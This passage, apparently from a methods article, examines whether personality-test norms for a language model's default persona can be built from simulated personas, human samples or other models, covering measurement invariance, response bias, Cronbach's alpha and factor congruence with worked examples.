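Here x is the answer to an item and W is the person's trait level, with an average of zero. The intercept τ is the typical answer of someone with an average trait level, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. With one trait and standardised scores, λ is the correlation between the answer and the trait level.

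The pattern of loadings across all items is the test's factor structure. Ideally, each item loads strongly on its own trait and close to zero on the others. "Tends to be quiet" should load negatively on extraversion before its scores are reversed.

Suppose that among simulated respondents the sociable items on an extraversion scale cluster with kindness, and the assertive ones with diligence. A default persona with T = 60 for extraversion might then be unusually kind, unusually diligent or a little of both, and the norm table would not show which. This would also mislead a developer who only wants to map the characters a model can play, because "extraversion" would be the wrong name for what the scale measures in those characters.

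### When two groups are comparable

Measurement invariance requires more than similar clusters. Formally, the distribution of answers x may depend on the trait level w but not on the group v:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

A person and a simulated respondent with the same trait level should therefore be equally likely to give each answer. Researchers usually test this in four steps, each requiring another part of the first equation to match between the two groups. The table follows *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025).

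| Level of invariance | What has to match | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | No scores yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much the trait varies |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Residual | Also the variance of ε | Raw scale scores |

A T-score compares raw scores, so it falls in the last row. For example, a hypothetical agreeableness scale has a human mean of 3.7 and an SD of 0.7. If simulated respondents have the same agreeableness levels as people but intercepts 0.3 higher, the norm mean becomes 4.0. A default persona with a raw score of 4.0 then gets T = 50 instead of 54, solely because of the higher intercepts.

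The last level matters because the SD includes ε:

variance of an item = λ² × variance of the trait + variance of ε

Simulated respondents could match people on everything except ε, the random part of each item response, and still have the wrong SD. This matters less on a long scale, because the random parts of different items largely cancel out.

### Agreeing with opposites

An early challenge came from Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They first gave a 50-item IPIP questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without personas, and compared the answers with those of about a million people. For each test-taker they calculated

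agreement bias = mean score on items that indicate a trait − mean score on items that indicate its opposite, after reversal

Someone who strongly agrees with every item scores 5 on the normally scored items and 1 on the reverse-scored ones, an agreement bias of 4. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people but still within the human range. The other two models had a bias of 1.5.

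If every simulated respondent had the same bias, it would cancel out on a scale with equal numbers of both kinds of item. On other scales it would move the norm mean. Assuming that the bias affects both kinds equally,

shift in the mean = (bias / 2) × (share of trait items − share of opposite items)

With a bias of 1.5 and a hypothetical scale with 70% trait items, the shift is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 points, or about four T-score points at an SD of 0.7. Differences in bias between respondents are worse for the factor structure. If some personas agree with every item more than others do, ratings of "is outgoing" and "tends to be quiet" can rise and fall together, and items cluster by wording instead of meaning.

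In a second experiment, the three models took the 60-item BFI-2. Without personas, most items had no variance at all for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even at a temperature of 1, which ruled out a factor analysis. Sühr and colleagues then used 100 short self-descriptions as personas, like those in Serapio-García and colleagues' work. None of the models produced the clean five-factor pattern found in people. GPT-4 separated items from their opposites to a limited extent, and the other two hardly did.

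The researchers also tested the expected structure with confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify in advance which items belong to which trait. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), is near 0 if the specified structure explains the correlations no better than treating all items as unrelated, and 1 if it fits perfectly. For the simulated respondents, the five-trait model scored between 0.24 and 0.58, below a common cut-off of 0.95.

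People's answers to the IPIP questionnaire also fell below the cut-off, at 0.71, so failing it does not by itself distinguish models from people. The two differed more clearly when the researchers allowed for three narrower facets within each BFI-2 trait and a general tendency to agree. The human data then fitted acceptably or nearly so, but the calculation failed to reach a solution for any of the models.

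The experiment was small by the guidelines Cipriani and colleagues cite, which recommend ten test-takers per item, or at least 300, for this kind of analysis. The models also date from 2023. The personas may have contributed as much to the result as the models did, because descriptions of hobbies and jobs give a model little basis for varying five traits independently.

### Why a high alpha proves little

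Reliability looked fine in the same data. For a scale with k items, Cronbach's alpha is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

When answers rise and fall together, the total score varies much more than the separate items would suggest, and alpha approaches 1. If all items have the same variance and an average correlation of r, this becomes

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

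The formula for alpha uses only the average correlation between items, so alpha can be high even when a scale measures two unrelated traits. In a hypothetical ten-item scale, five items correlate at 0.6 with one another, the other five do the same, and the two halves are uncorrelated. The average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.78, which most testers would accept.

Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94 when given its earlier answers, compared with 0.87 for people, but the factor model for a single trait fit its answers worse, with a CFI of 0.49 compared with 0.79. The factor model fit GPT-4's answers much better, with a CFI of 0.78, and their alpha was 0.92. Sühr and colleagues argue that alpha isn't evidence of reliability when the factor model behind it doesn't fit.

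A persona that states the trait makes alpha even less informative. In a larger comparison, Wang, Zou and colleagues, in *Not Yet*, gave the BFI-2 to three models and 1,559 people. They used 300 PersonaChat characters and 300 prompts with trait adjectives, such as "You are extremely friendly, extremely energetic". The results for GPT-4 were:

| | People | PersonaChat | Trait adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
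| Alpha, range over five traits | 0.86–0.95 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Average correlation between traits, ignoring sign | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| CFI of the five-trait model | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Trait adjectives gave the highest alphas and the worst fit. GPT-3.5 with PersonaChat characters had the lowest alphas, from 0.67 to 0.85, but its CFI of 0.86 was as good as the CFI for human respondents.

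Nobody tells human test-takers how extraverted to be, so consistent answers are some evidence of a lasting trait. When a developer writes "extremely energetic" into a simulated respondent's prompt, the consistency comes from that description. Cronbach's alpha then mainly measures how well the model follows the prompt.

Describing personas by their traits also blurs distinctions that people's answers preserve. Intellectual curiosity and creative imagination are separate facets of open-mindedness. They correlate at 0.74 in people, but at 0.97 in GPT-4's answers when the prompts contain trait adjectives. Different traits also correlated more strongly than they do in people, although each prompt took all its adjectives from one trait. GPT-4 seems to have inferred the other four traits from that one, so a character described as organised also became kind.

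A stronger positive correlation between two traits makes it rarer to score much higher on one than on the other. The SD of the difference between two T-scores is 10 × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the traits. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at 0.33 in people and at 0.73 in GPT-4's answers with trait adjectives, which gives SDs of 11.6 and 7.3. If scores follow a bell curve, about 10% of people are at least 15 points higher on agreeableness than on conscientiousness, compared with 2% of the simulated respondents. Measured against simulated norms, an assistant that is kind but rather disorganised would therefore look much more unusual than it is.

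### Ten factors instead of six

The questionnaires in these experiments had a structure that researchers had already established in people. Mercer and colleagues instead repeated the 2004 study that led to HEXACO, in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives and their answers formed six factors. Mercer and colleagues replaced the people with the 310 GPT-4 biographies described earlier.

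With six factors, the simulated answers produced recognisable versions of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, but nothing that clearly matched conscientiousness or emotionality. Three of the six factors had negative alphas. The researchers preferred a ten-factor version because it had the highest average alpha, 0.73. This is a weak reason, given what alpha can't detect. A low or negative alpha can also mean that the scorer did not reverse-score opposite items, and some of the weaker factors mix opposites such as "messy" and "overneat".

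Emotionality split into three of the ten factors: one about gender, with adjectives such as "womanly" and "masculine", one about sentimentality and one about anxiety. Openness also split across different factors.

The same personas then took the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. Their emotionality scores correlated at 0.69 with the gender factor, so an emotionality norm from this sample would probably depend a good deal on its mix of men and women. The adjective ratings and the questionnaire agreed much better on conscientiousness, with an absolute correlation of 0.93. GPT-4's answers were therefore consistent across the two tests but did not have the structure found in human answers.

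Personas agreed with both of two opposite traits less often than in the 2023 experiments. Mercer and colleagues checked 342 pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "unkind", and 83% had a consistency of at least 0.75 out of 1. In the exceptions, personas agreed with whatever they could present as a virtue. For example, many called themselves both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", explaining the first as openness to new ideas and the second as steadfastness.

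The second set of biographies produced no honesty factor, which the researchers attribute to the personas' milder faults. Factor analysis can only find a trait if respondents differ on it, and these personas had all rejected adjectives such as "deceitful" and "untrustworthy". The factor structure of a simulated sample therefore depends partly on which faults the developer's prompt produced.

### When the structure matches but the scores don't

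Results for narrower questionnaires are more favourable. In each of four preregistered studies, Cipriani and colleagues compared about 300 respondents simulated by GPT-4o-mini with a similar number of people in the UK. The personas specified only age, gender and, in three studies, ethnicity. Two of the four scales already existed and measured noticing climate change and confidence with information technology. The researchers used simulated answers to develop the other two, on shame about using AI and anxiety about AI, and then gave those scales to people.

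| Scale | Same factor structure | Metric | Scalar | Residual | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | No | No | No | No | No |
| Information technology | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Shame about AI use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anxiety about AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows are the best evidence for simulation. The researchers fixed the structure before any person had taken the scales, so GPT-4o-mini can't have copied it from published results for those scales. Scalar invariance was borderline for the shame scale, where the CFI fell by 0.011, just over the usual limit of 0.010.

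By contrast, the failures at the residual level were large. On the anxiety scale, the CFI fell from 0.95 to 0.39 when the researchers required the residuals (ε) to have the same variance in both groups. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that simulated data can help with the early development of a scale but not with individual scores, which norm tables are used to interpret.

None of the four was a personality test. The anxiety scale has groups of items about jobs, privacy and conscious machines, and a model may be able to group such items by subject matter alone. The link between items for the same Big Five trait is often less obvious, as with being talkative and being full of energy.

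A check within the simulated sample can't replace the comparison with people. On both new scales, simulated men and women passed all four levels of invariance with each other, even though neither group passed the last level with people.

### Answers that hang together too tightly

GPT-4's inflated correlations between traits have a parallel in political and social attitudes. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models prompted with demographic personas with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude items. It measured constraint, or how far a person's position on one issue limits their likely positions on others.

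One of their measures is the share of all variance that a single dimension can explain. If p items all correlate at r, this share is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

If every pair of items on a 52-item test had a correlation of 0.1, the largest dimension would explain 12% of the variance. At a correlation of 0.3, it would explain 31%. These correlations are invented, but they show how quickly moderate correlations between items produce one dominant dimension.

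Constraint was substantially higher across the models than in people. The simulated answers overemphasised the main dimension and lacked some of the weaker patterns in human answers. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for the personas' demographic characteristics, constraint fell much more for the models than for people, so much of the excess came from the demographic labels in the prompt. This fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that a persona's facts determine its answers too strongly.

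A model may still have learned which attitudes go together. Ma and Powell's *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* tested GPT-4o on human attitudes, including some on dissimilar topics, and found that it could recreate the correlations between pairs of them. A norm sample requires a set of respondents whose answers show those correlations at the right strength, which is harder to produce.

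### Putting a number on the match

Researchers often summarise the similarity of two factor structures with Tucker's congruence coefficient. For one trait, with λ_H for an item's loading in people and λ_S for its loading in simulated respondents, it is

φ = Σ(λ_H × λ_S) / √(Σλ_H² × Σλ_S²)

A value of 1 means the loadings have the same relative sizes. By convention, 0.85 to 0.94 is fair similarity, and 0.95 or more means the factors are practically equal. "Fair" is a generous word. Suppose four items load on a trait at 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 in people, but at 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 in simulated respondents. Half the items barely measure the trait in the second group, yet φ is 0.86. (These loadings are invented.)

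*Beyond Persona Prompting*, by Nicola Milano and Davide Marocco, uses this coefficient to compare persona prompts with a specially trained model. They drew each simulated respondent's five trait scores from the distribution of human scores. They wrote these scores into the persona prompts either as numbers or as labels from "very low" to "very high".

For the trained version, the researchers kept the language model fixed and added small components that take the five scores directly as numerical input. They trained these components on 15,775 people's answers to 30 of the 50 items in an IPIP questionnaire. They used the other 20 items to test whether the structure carried over to items outside the training, but also to choose the final version. They also tested the trained version on the BFI-2, whose items are entirely different.

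| Source of answers | 20 held-out items | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Trained model, two versions | 0.84–0.86 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Persona prompt with numbers | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Persona prompt with labels | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No information about traits | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Responses generated from persona prompts were closer to the human structure than those generated with no information, but still far from it, even though the prompts stated all five traits. Training closed much but not all of the gap. In the trained model, neuroticism matched the human structure least well, with a congruence of about 0.74 on the held-out items, compared with 0.98 between human half-samples.

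The persona figures come from one run of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that fits on a home computer. A model that small may be bad at playing a described character. In Mercer and colleagues' replication, a three-billion-parameter Llama model's questionnaire scores correlated on average only 0.22 with GPT-4's adjective ratings of the same personas, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for three larger models. Milano and Marocco also trained a version with eight billion parameters, which reached 0.87, but they report no persona-prompt results for it, so their comparison can't show how well persona prompts work in a leading model.

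*Not Yet* found congruence (φ) of at least 0.96 on each of the BFI-2's five traits for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with both kinds of persona, but this does not settle whether the test measures the same traits in simulated respondents. The analysis used three facet scores per trait instead of single items, and it fixed in advance which facets belonged to which trait. With three fairly high loadings, φ is almost bound to be high. For example, comparing loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the same loadings in reverse order gives 0.97. Milano and Marocco let each item load on any trait, which is a much harder test. How a large model with ordinary persona prompts would do on that test is still unknown.

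In their temperature experiment, the spread of answers changed between temperatures of 0.4 and 1.2, but the trained models' average congruence varied by less than 0.05. So for a model of any size, raising the temperature to correct the SD of the norms won't fix a wrong factor structure, and a good structure doesn't show that the SD is right.

### How desirability imitates validity

Another way to validate a test is to check whether its scores predict other measures. For example, conscientious people tend to have more grit (persistence towards long-term goals). Milano and Marocco gave their simulated respondents scales for grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, none of which had been used in training. They correlated each scale with the five traits and compared the pattern with published human results. The average match was 0.87, which seems like strong evidence of validity.

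They then tried a pattern that contains no information from the model, in which every good quality goes with every other. Grit, for instance, gets +1 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and −1 for neuroticism. This "halo" matched the human results at 0.82 on average, and did slightly better than the model on self-esteem and leadership. A model that made some characters generally admirable and others generally flawed could therefore pass such a test without distinguishing one trait from another.

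A stricter analysis estimated each trait's contribution while holding the other four constant. In all ten trained models, as in people, conscientiousness best predicted grit and extraversion best predicted leadership. The expected trait was the strongest predictor of self-esteem in only five of the models, and of procrastination in only six.

The halo still appeared in a direct comparison with 4,029 people. Grit correlated with conscientiousness about equally in people (0.56) and in the simulation (0.54), but its correlation with openness was only 0.08 in people, compared with 0.37 in the simulation.

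A halo differs from general desirability bias, in which everyone makes themselves look good. General bias moves the norm mean, whereas a halo changes how traits relate to one another, so a sample can have one without the other. The simulated respondents in *Not Yet* often showed less desirability bias than people did. Wang and colleagues had 142 human resources practitioners rate how desirable each BFI-2 item was on a seven-point scale. For each extra point of desirability, people's average answer rose by 0.46, compared with 0.12 for GPT-4 with PersonaChat characters and 0.17 for GPT-4 with trait adjectives. Llama 3 with PersonaChat characters was close to people, at 0.47.

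Milano and Marocco recommend simulated samples for screening draft items before a human pilot, but write that such samples "should not serve for norming". They also advise extra caution with tests that have many items about negative emotions. Their advice applies to their own trained model, which came much closer to the human structure than the persona prompts they compared it with.

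## Is it circular to score a model against its own simulations?

Milano and Marocco warn about simulated samples that stand in for people. Within-model norms are open to a further objection, because the same model produces both the score and the norms.

Scoring a model against its own simulations is strictly circular if the method fixes the result in advance, as it does when the norms come from repeated runs of the default persona. Using simulated personas as the norm sample avoids this, because the default persona can score anywhere among them, but three problems remain. The default persona and the simulated respondents may share a bias, which comparing them would not reveal. Updating the model changes the norm as well as the score. Developers may take agreement between simulations as evidence that the simulations are right.

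### When a shared bias cancels out

Write the default persona's score as t + b, where t is its level of the trait and b is what response bias adds, for example through a habit of agreeing with every statement. The norm mean is m + c, the simulated respondents' average trait level plus the average effect of bias on their scores. With s as the norm SD,

z = ((t + b) − (m + c)) / s = ((t − m) + (b − c)) / s

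The bias cancels only if b equals c. This possible cancellation is the best defence of within-model norms, because human norms leave nearly all of a model's bias in its score if people answer with little bias.

In an invented example, t is 3.8, m is 3.5 and s is 0.5, so the T-score without bias would be 56. The default persona's bias is 0.4, so it scores 4.2 in every row.

| Bias in the norm sample (c) | Norm mean | T-score |
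|---|---|---|
| 0 (people with the same trait mean and SD) | 3.5 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 62 |
| 0.4 (same as the default persona) | 3.9 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 52 |

A developer can check whether b equals c. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give formulas that separate bias from trait. They rely on the fact that a trait moves ratings of trait items and opposite items in different directions, whereas a habit of agreeing moves both the same way. If F is the average rating of the trait items and R the average rating of the opposite items before reversal, then on a five-point scale

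trait level = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A default persona with F = 4.2 and R = 2.6 has a trait level of 3.8 and a bias of 0.4. Simulated respondents who average 3.6 on both trait items and opposite items would have a trait level of 3.0 and a bias of 0.6. If they average 2.6 on opposite items instead, their trait level is 3.5 and their bias is 0.1, as in the second row of the table.

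An even simpler check is to calculate the T-score twice, once from the trait items and once from the opposite items after reversal. With these last figures and an SD of 0.5 for both sets, the trait items give T = 62 and the opposite items give T = 50. The two would agree if b equalled c. Their average, 56, is the unbiased T-score, because this kind of bias cancels on a balanced scale. The defence of within-model norms therefore matters most for questionnaires with few reverse-scored items.

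Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, F and R correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Among models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. If trait and bias are independent, bias accounts for a share of (1 + correlation) / 2 of the differences between respondents. That share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Some models tended to agree and others to disagree, so a correction for one model could make another's score worse. A model's bias was also more stable within one questionnaire than between questionnaires, so developers would have to check each questionnaire separately.

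These results give b but not c, because the researchers tested each model only in its default state. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) hints at how much personas might share. It examines the internal features of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, while the model answers as itself and as four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. Features that produce typical assistant behaviour, such as offering help, were active in 82% of default answers on average and in 57% of the personas' answers. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of answers for the default and for each persona.

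If response bias behaves like these features, only part of it would cancel, but this extrapolates a long way from emotional conversations with one small model. The same features were mostly inactive when the model wrote a story about a character, so c may also depend on whether the prompt asks the model to be the persona or to write about it.

The check with opposite items would also miss desirability bias, which raises agreeableness scores and lowers neuroticism scores just as a real trait difference would. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports that this bias was large in nine models answering as personas, and much smaller when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements.

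### A norm that moves with the model

Subtracting the norm mean removes everything that the default persona and the simulated respondents have in common, including real changes in behaviour. Suppose an update makes a model's default persona score half a point higher on agreeableness, and its simulated respondents do the same. These figures are invented:

| | Before the update | After the update |
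|---|---|---|
| Default persona's score | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Simulated mean | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Simulated SD | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| z with recalculated norms | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| z with the old norms | 1.0 | 2.25 |

The T-score stays at 60 with norms recalculated after the update, so the update seems to have changed nothing. It rises to 72.5 with frozen norms, the table from before the update.

Which figure is right depends on how the model changed. If the updated model agrees more with everything, the extra half point is bias, and the recalculated norms correctly remove it. If the default persona and all the other characters have become kinder, the frozen norms show a real change that the recalculated ones hide. The opposite items can help tell these cases apart, because greater agreement with everything would raise their ratings before reversal, while greater kindness would lower them.

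A model update can also change the norm without changing the default persona. If the update makes the model better at playing varied characters, the SD of the simulated personas' scores might rise from 0.4 to 0.8 while their mean stays the same. The default persona's T-score would then fall from 60 to 55, even though its answers hadn't changed.

Training can also affect some items more than others. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that, compared with base models, models trained to follow instructions gave stronger characteristic answers on a 40-item values questionnaire, but not on versions of the items with fewer clues to the value being measured. Training might therefore change a model's T-score on a questionnaire that plainly names the traits it measures, but not on a subtler one.

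Evidence that a norm is sound doesn't carry over to the next version of the model either. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to establish the properties of a simulated sample for each way of generating it. Since the choices that Cummins varied could also change a norm, a developer who wants to measure the effect of an update has to keep the personas, prompts and settings fixed. Keeping the raw answers also helps, because a company may withdraw the old model before anyone thinks of a new analysis.

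Comparing two different models raises the same problem as comparing two versions of one model. In another invented example, model A's default persona scores 4.0 against a simulated mean of 3.6 and an SD of 0.4, so its T-score is 60. Model B's default persona scores 4.5 against a simulated mean of 4.4 and an SD of 0.2, so its T-score is 55. Model B gave more agreeable answers but got the lower T-score. Comparing these T-scores is like comparing pupils from different schools by their class rank. Model A's higher T-score means that its default persona stands out more among its own simulated respondents than model B's does, not that A is the more agreeable assistant.

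Scoring both models with one table solves this, as with *MindShift*'s pooled-model norms or a frozen cohort of models. But the biases then no longer cancel. On a common norm with SD s, the difference between the two models is

z_A − z_B = ((t_A − t_B) + (b_A − b_B)) / s

Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that the second bracket could be larger than the first on a questionnaire with few reverse-scored items. Developers who want to compare models therefore need a balanced questionnaire or a separate correction for bias. Within-model norms may remove the bias, but they don't allow comparisons between models.

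### Simulations that agree with one another

A developer might try to check a simulated norm by generating a second simulated sample. If the second sample gives nearly the same mean and SD, the norm is reproducible, but both samples may be wrong in the same way. In the notation above, averaging more simulated samples brings the result closer to m + c, not to m.

Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested how far reproducibility and accuracy can diverge, as CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Consistently Wrong*, the blog of a German research consortium, describes. They ran a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples and generated 21 simulated ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables. They generated the simulated respondents in three ways and measured how consistently the results repeated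 from wave to wave:

| Source of respondents | Average consistency pass rate |
|---|---|
| One prompt for a whole batch | 0.59 |
| Respondents built up one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then a larger sample based on them | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The third method reproduced its own results almost as well as the human survey reproduced its own. But average alignment with human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all simulated conditions, and the better methods improved alignment much less than consistency. Scales with several items and relationships between variables, both relevant to personality norms, were less stable than demographics and broad preferences.

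Repeatability is still somewhat useful as a check, because a norm that changes every week must be wrong some weeks. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) proposes comparing how often simulated respondents repeat their answers with how often people do. It treats agreement above the human level as a fault too, called excess consistency. A developer who only maximises agreement between runs could therefore make a sample less realistic.

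*The Personality Trap* ran a whole chain of tests without new human answers. Models wrote personas from simulated students' answers to an Eysenck questionnaire. The personas then took the same questionnaire, and one set also took a Big Five test. The researchers compared the new answers with the old ones and the two tests with each other. This is a reasonable way to check whether a persona expresses the traits that went into it, which was their aim, but it can't show whether the scores match those of real students.

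The personas' gender shows the difference. The researchers had GPT-4o write the set of personas ten times. On average, 26% of the personas were women, with an SD of 1.4 percentage points between sets. The student group on which the original simulation was based was 79% women. GPT-4o couldn't have known this because it had only the questionnaire answers, but repeating the procedure would not have revealed the gap.

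### How a model's own answers compare with human norms

Using human scores avoids this circularity. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues compared human scores with the answers that models give when they know nothing about the person. They tested GPT-4 and three small open models on the 60-item BFI-2. In one condition, the models answered as the person who had written a set of Facebook posts. In another, they received no posts and answered about themselves. The researchers treat these answers as reflecting the trait distribution a model has learned in training.

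The researchers used both kinds of answers to predict the Big Five scores of 125 Facebook users. For comparison, they drew random scores from a distribution based on more than 130,000 people who had taken a Big Five test online. On openness, the answers that Gemma and Llama gave without any posts were off by 0.47 points on average, compared with 0.68 for the random scores. On agreeableness, Mistral's error was 0.54, compared with 0.75 for the random scores.

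A constant guess near the users' average would have done about as well as the models, so their lower error doesn't show that they had learned a better distribution than the human one. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.80 SD, while drawing a random score from the correct distribution gives 1.13 SD. The constant guess therefore has about 71% of the error of random draws, and the models' errors were 69% and 72% of those for the random scores. Repeated runs at a temperature of zero were almost identical, so each model's built-in "distribution" was close to a single profile.

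Some of these profiles were not near the users' average. With the whole questionnaire in one prompt, Llama's error on agreeableness was 1.33 points, about twice the users' SD. A model's default answers can therefore be close to the human average on one trait and far from it on another, and either way they don't provide the spread needed for a norm.

When the models did receive posts, their answers often stayed close to their default answers or to the human average. It might seem that personas drawn towards the default would make within-model norms useless, but an even pull would do no harm. Take an invented default persona with a score of 4.4, when people have a mean of 3.7 and an SD of 0.7. Its T-score on human norms is 60. Now let every simulated respondent's score fall halfway between the matching person's score and 4.4. The simulated mean is 4.05 and the SD is 0.35, so

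T = 50 + 10 × (4.4 − 4.05) / 0.35 = 60

The distance from the mean and the SD have both halved, so the T-score stays the same. When scores are compressed around the human mean instead, only the SD shrinks, which is how a T-score of 55 could become 71 in the earlier example.

In practice, the pull is unlikely to be so uniform. Random variation between simulated respondents with an SD of 0.3 would lower the T-score in this example to 58. Ahn and colleagues found that the digital twins' answers were not simply the human answers with less spread.

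### Locating the default persona among a model's characters

The objection is much weaker if the developer only wants to know how the default persona compares with the other characters a model can play. Whatever all the characters share is then irrelevant, so there is no reason to keep it in the score.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped such characters in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model played 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a hive. For each role, it answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers left out answers that didn't express the role and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest. They then subtracted the average across all roles, much as a within-model norm subtracts the simulated mean, and looked for the main dimensions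 along which the roles differed.

In all three models, the largest dimension ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues scaled each dimension so that its two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The default persona was extreme on the largest dimension, only 0.03 from the end with the evaluators and consultants. It was fairly ordinary on the next nine, where it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

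This map uses no human data and needs none, because the result isn't about people. But positions on the map depend on the two most extreme roles, so they aren't percentiles. Adding one even more extreme role could move the default persona towards the middle while changing its rank by at most one place. The researchers developed the list of roles with another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a different list could have different extremes. The map also describes internal activity, and its largest dimension is not a Big Five trait, so a default persona near the edge of the map could still have an average T-score for agreeableness.

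*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) provides similar evidence from a questionnaire. Three models took a HEXACO test when prompted to be high in one trait, when prompted to be low in it, and with no such prompt. On all six traits, the default score fell between the other two. Personas with stated traits can therefore extend beyond the default persona in both directions, which is necessary for showing its position. The paper describes this as "legibility, not fidelity", since a model can raise or lower each trait on request without reproducing how traits go together in people.

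The map also gives a reason to doubt that b equals c. A default persona at the edge of the largest dimension is not typical of the set, so it may not share the typical member's response habits.

### Is a model an individual or a population?

Whether a model can supply its own norm sample also depends on what counts as one test-taker. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary a little, or whether its probabilities for different answers form a population from which each run draws one individual. They leave the question open, treating models as individuals when they measure agreement bias and as populations when they add personas.

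There is good evidence that models have stable characteristics of their own. Shao and colleagues could identify a model from its questionnaire answers, although general response habits could explain some of that. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to remove those habits. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness and morality, five times each, and split every rating into parts:

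rating = overall average + shared view of the word + model's general bias + model's own reaction to the word + noise

The models' own reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the others than from those of other models.

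The study used word ratings without personas, so it doesn't show whether a model's characters share these reactions. If they do, within-model norms would subtract both the model's bias and part of what makes it distinctive. A developer who sees the model as an individual would not want to lose the distinctive part.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, explicitly treat each of their 17 models as an individual. They leave out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because both need a sample of individuals, and it is unclear how to construct one from language models. They also point out that Serapio-García and colleagues' evidence of validity could depend on which personas they chose. Meyer and colleagues also count each model as one respondent, but call the definition of a "model individual" an open question.

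Danilov and colleagues' findings don't fully fit either view. Their personas kept much of the assistant's core, so they were not independent individuals, but they differed from one another in tone and subject matter.

For norms, the question becomes easier once a developer has named the reference population. Suppose 1,000 personas played by one model are meant to represent the characters of language models in general. They all share that model's peculiarities. If this alone makes their scores correlate at 0.1, an invented figure, the formula for effective sample size gives

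N_eff = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 9.9

Adding more personas could never raise the effective sample size above 10, which is 1 divided by the correlation. The developer would need more models instead. If the personas are meant to represent only the characters of that one model, its peculiarities belong to the reference population and don't reduce the effective sample size.

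## Which other reference groups are available, and what can simulated respondents add?

A developer who doesn't want a norm to reflect one model's peculiarities can compare the default persona with people or with other models, or can relate the score to behaviour without using a comparison group. Researchers have recently tried all three approaches.

### Human norms

Shao and colleagues compared nine models with people on a 50-item IPIP questionnaire. The human answers came from a public file of 1,015,341 online test records. The researchers kept the 603,322 records with answers to all 50 items and an internet address that appeared only once.

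With so many people, the standard error of the human mean is about 0.01 T-score points. But the filters removed duplicate and incomplete records without balancing age, country or education, so the reference population is roughly "people who take personality tests online", which is the kind of vague group that IPIP warns about.

A more serious objection is that the items may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. The models were instructed to answer as an AI and to write "N/A" if an item had no stable counterpart in an AI. Even with up to five attempts per item, they gave no valid answer to 18% of the Big Five items, including 25% of those on extraversion and 27% of those on emotional stability. Across all seven questionnaires, the share of items without a valid answer ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures also include refusals and formatting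 errors, so they don't show exactly how often the models answered "N/A".

Shao and colleagues averaged only the items a model answered, so its score and the human norm can cover different items. In an invented example, a model answers seven of ten emotional stability items, averaging 3.8, and skips three about moods. People average 3.4 on those seven items and 2.6 on the other three, or 3.16 overall, with an SD of 0.8. The model's T-score is 58 against the full human norm but 55 against people's answers to the same seven items. A developer who has people's answers to each item can avoid this error by recalculating the human norm for each model, using only the items it answered.

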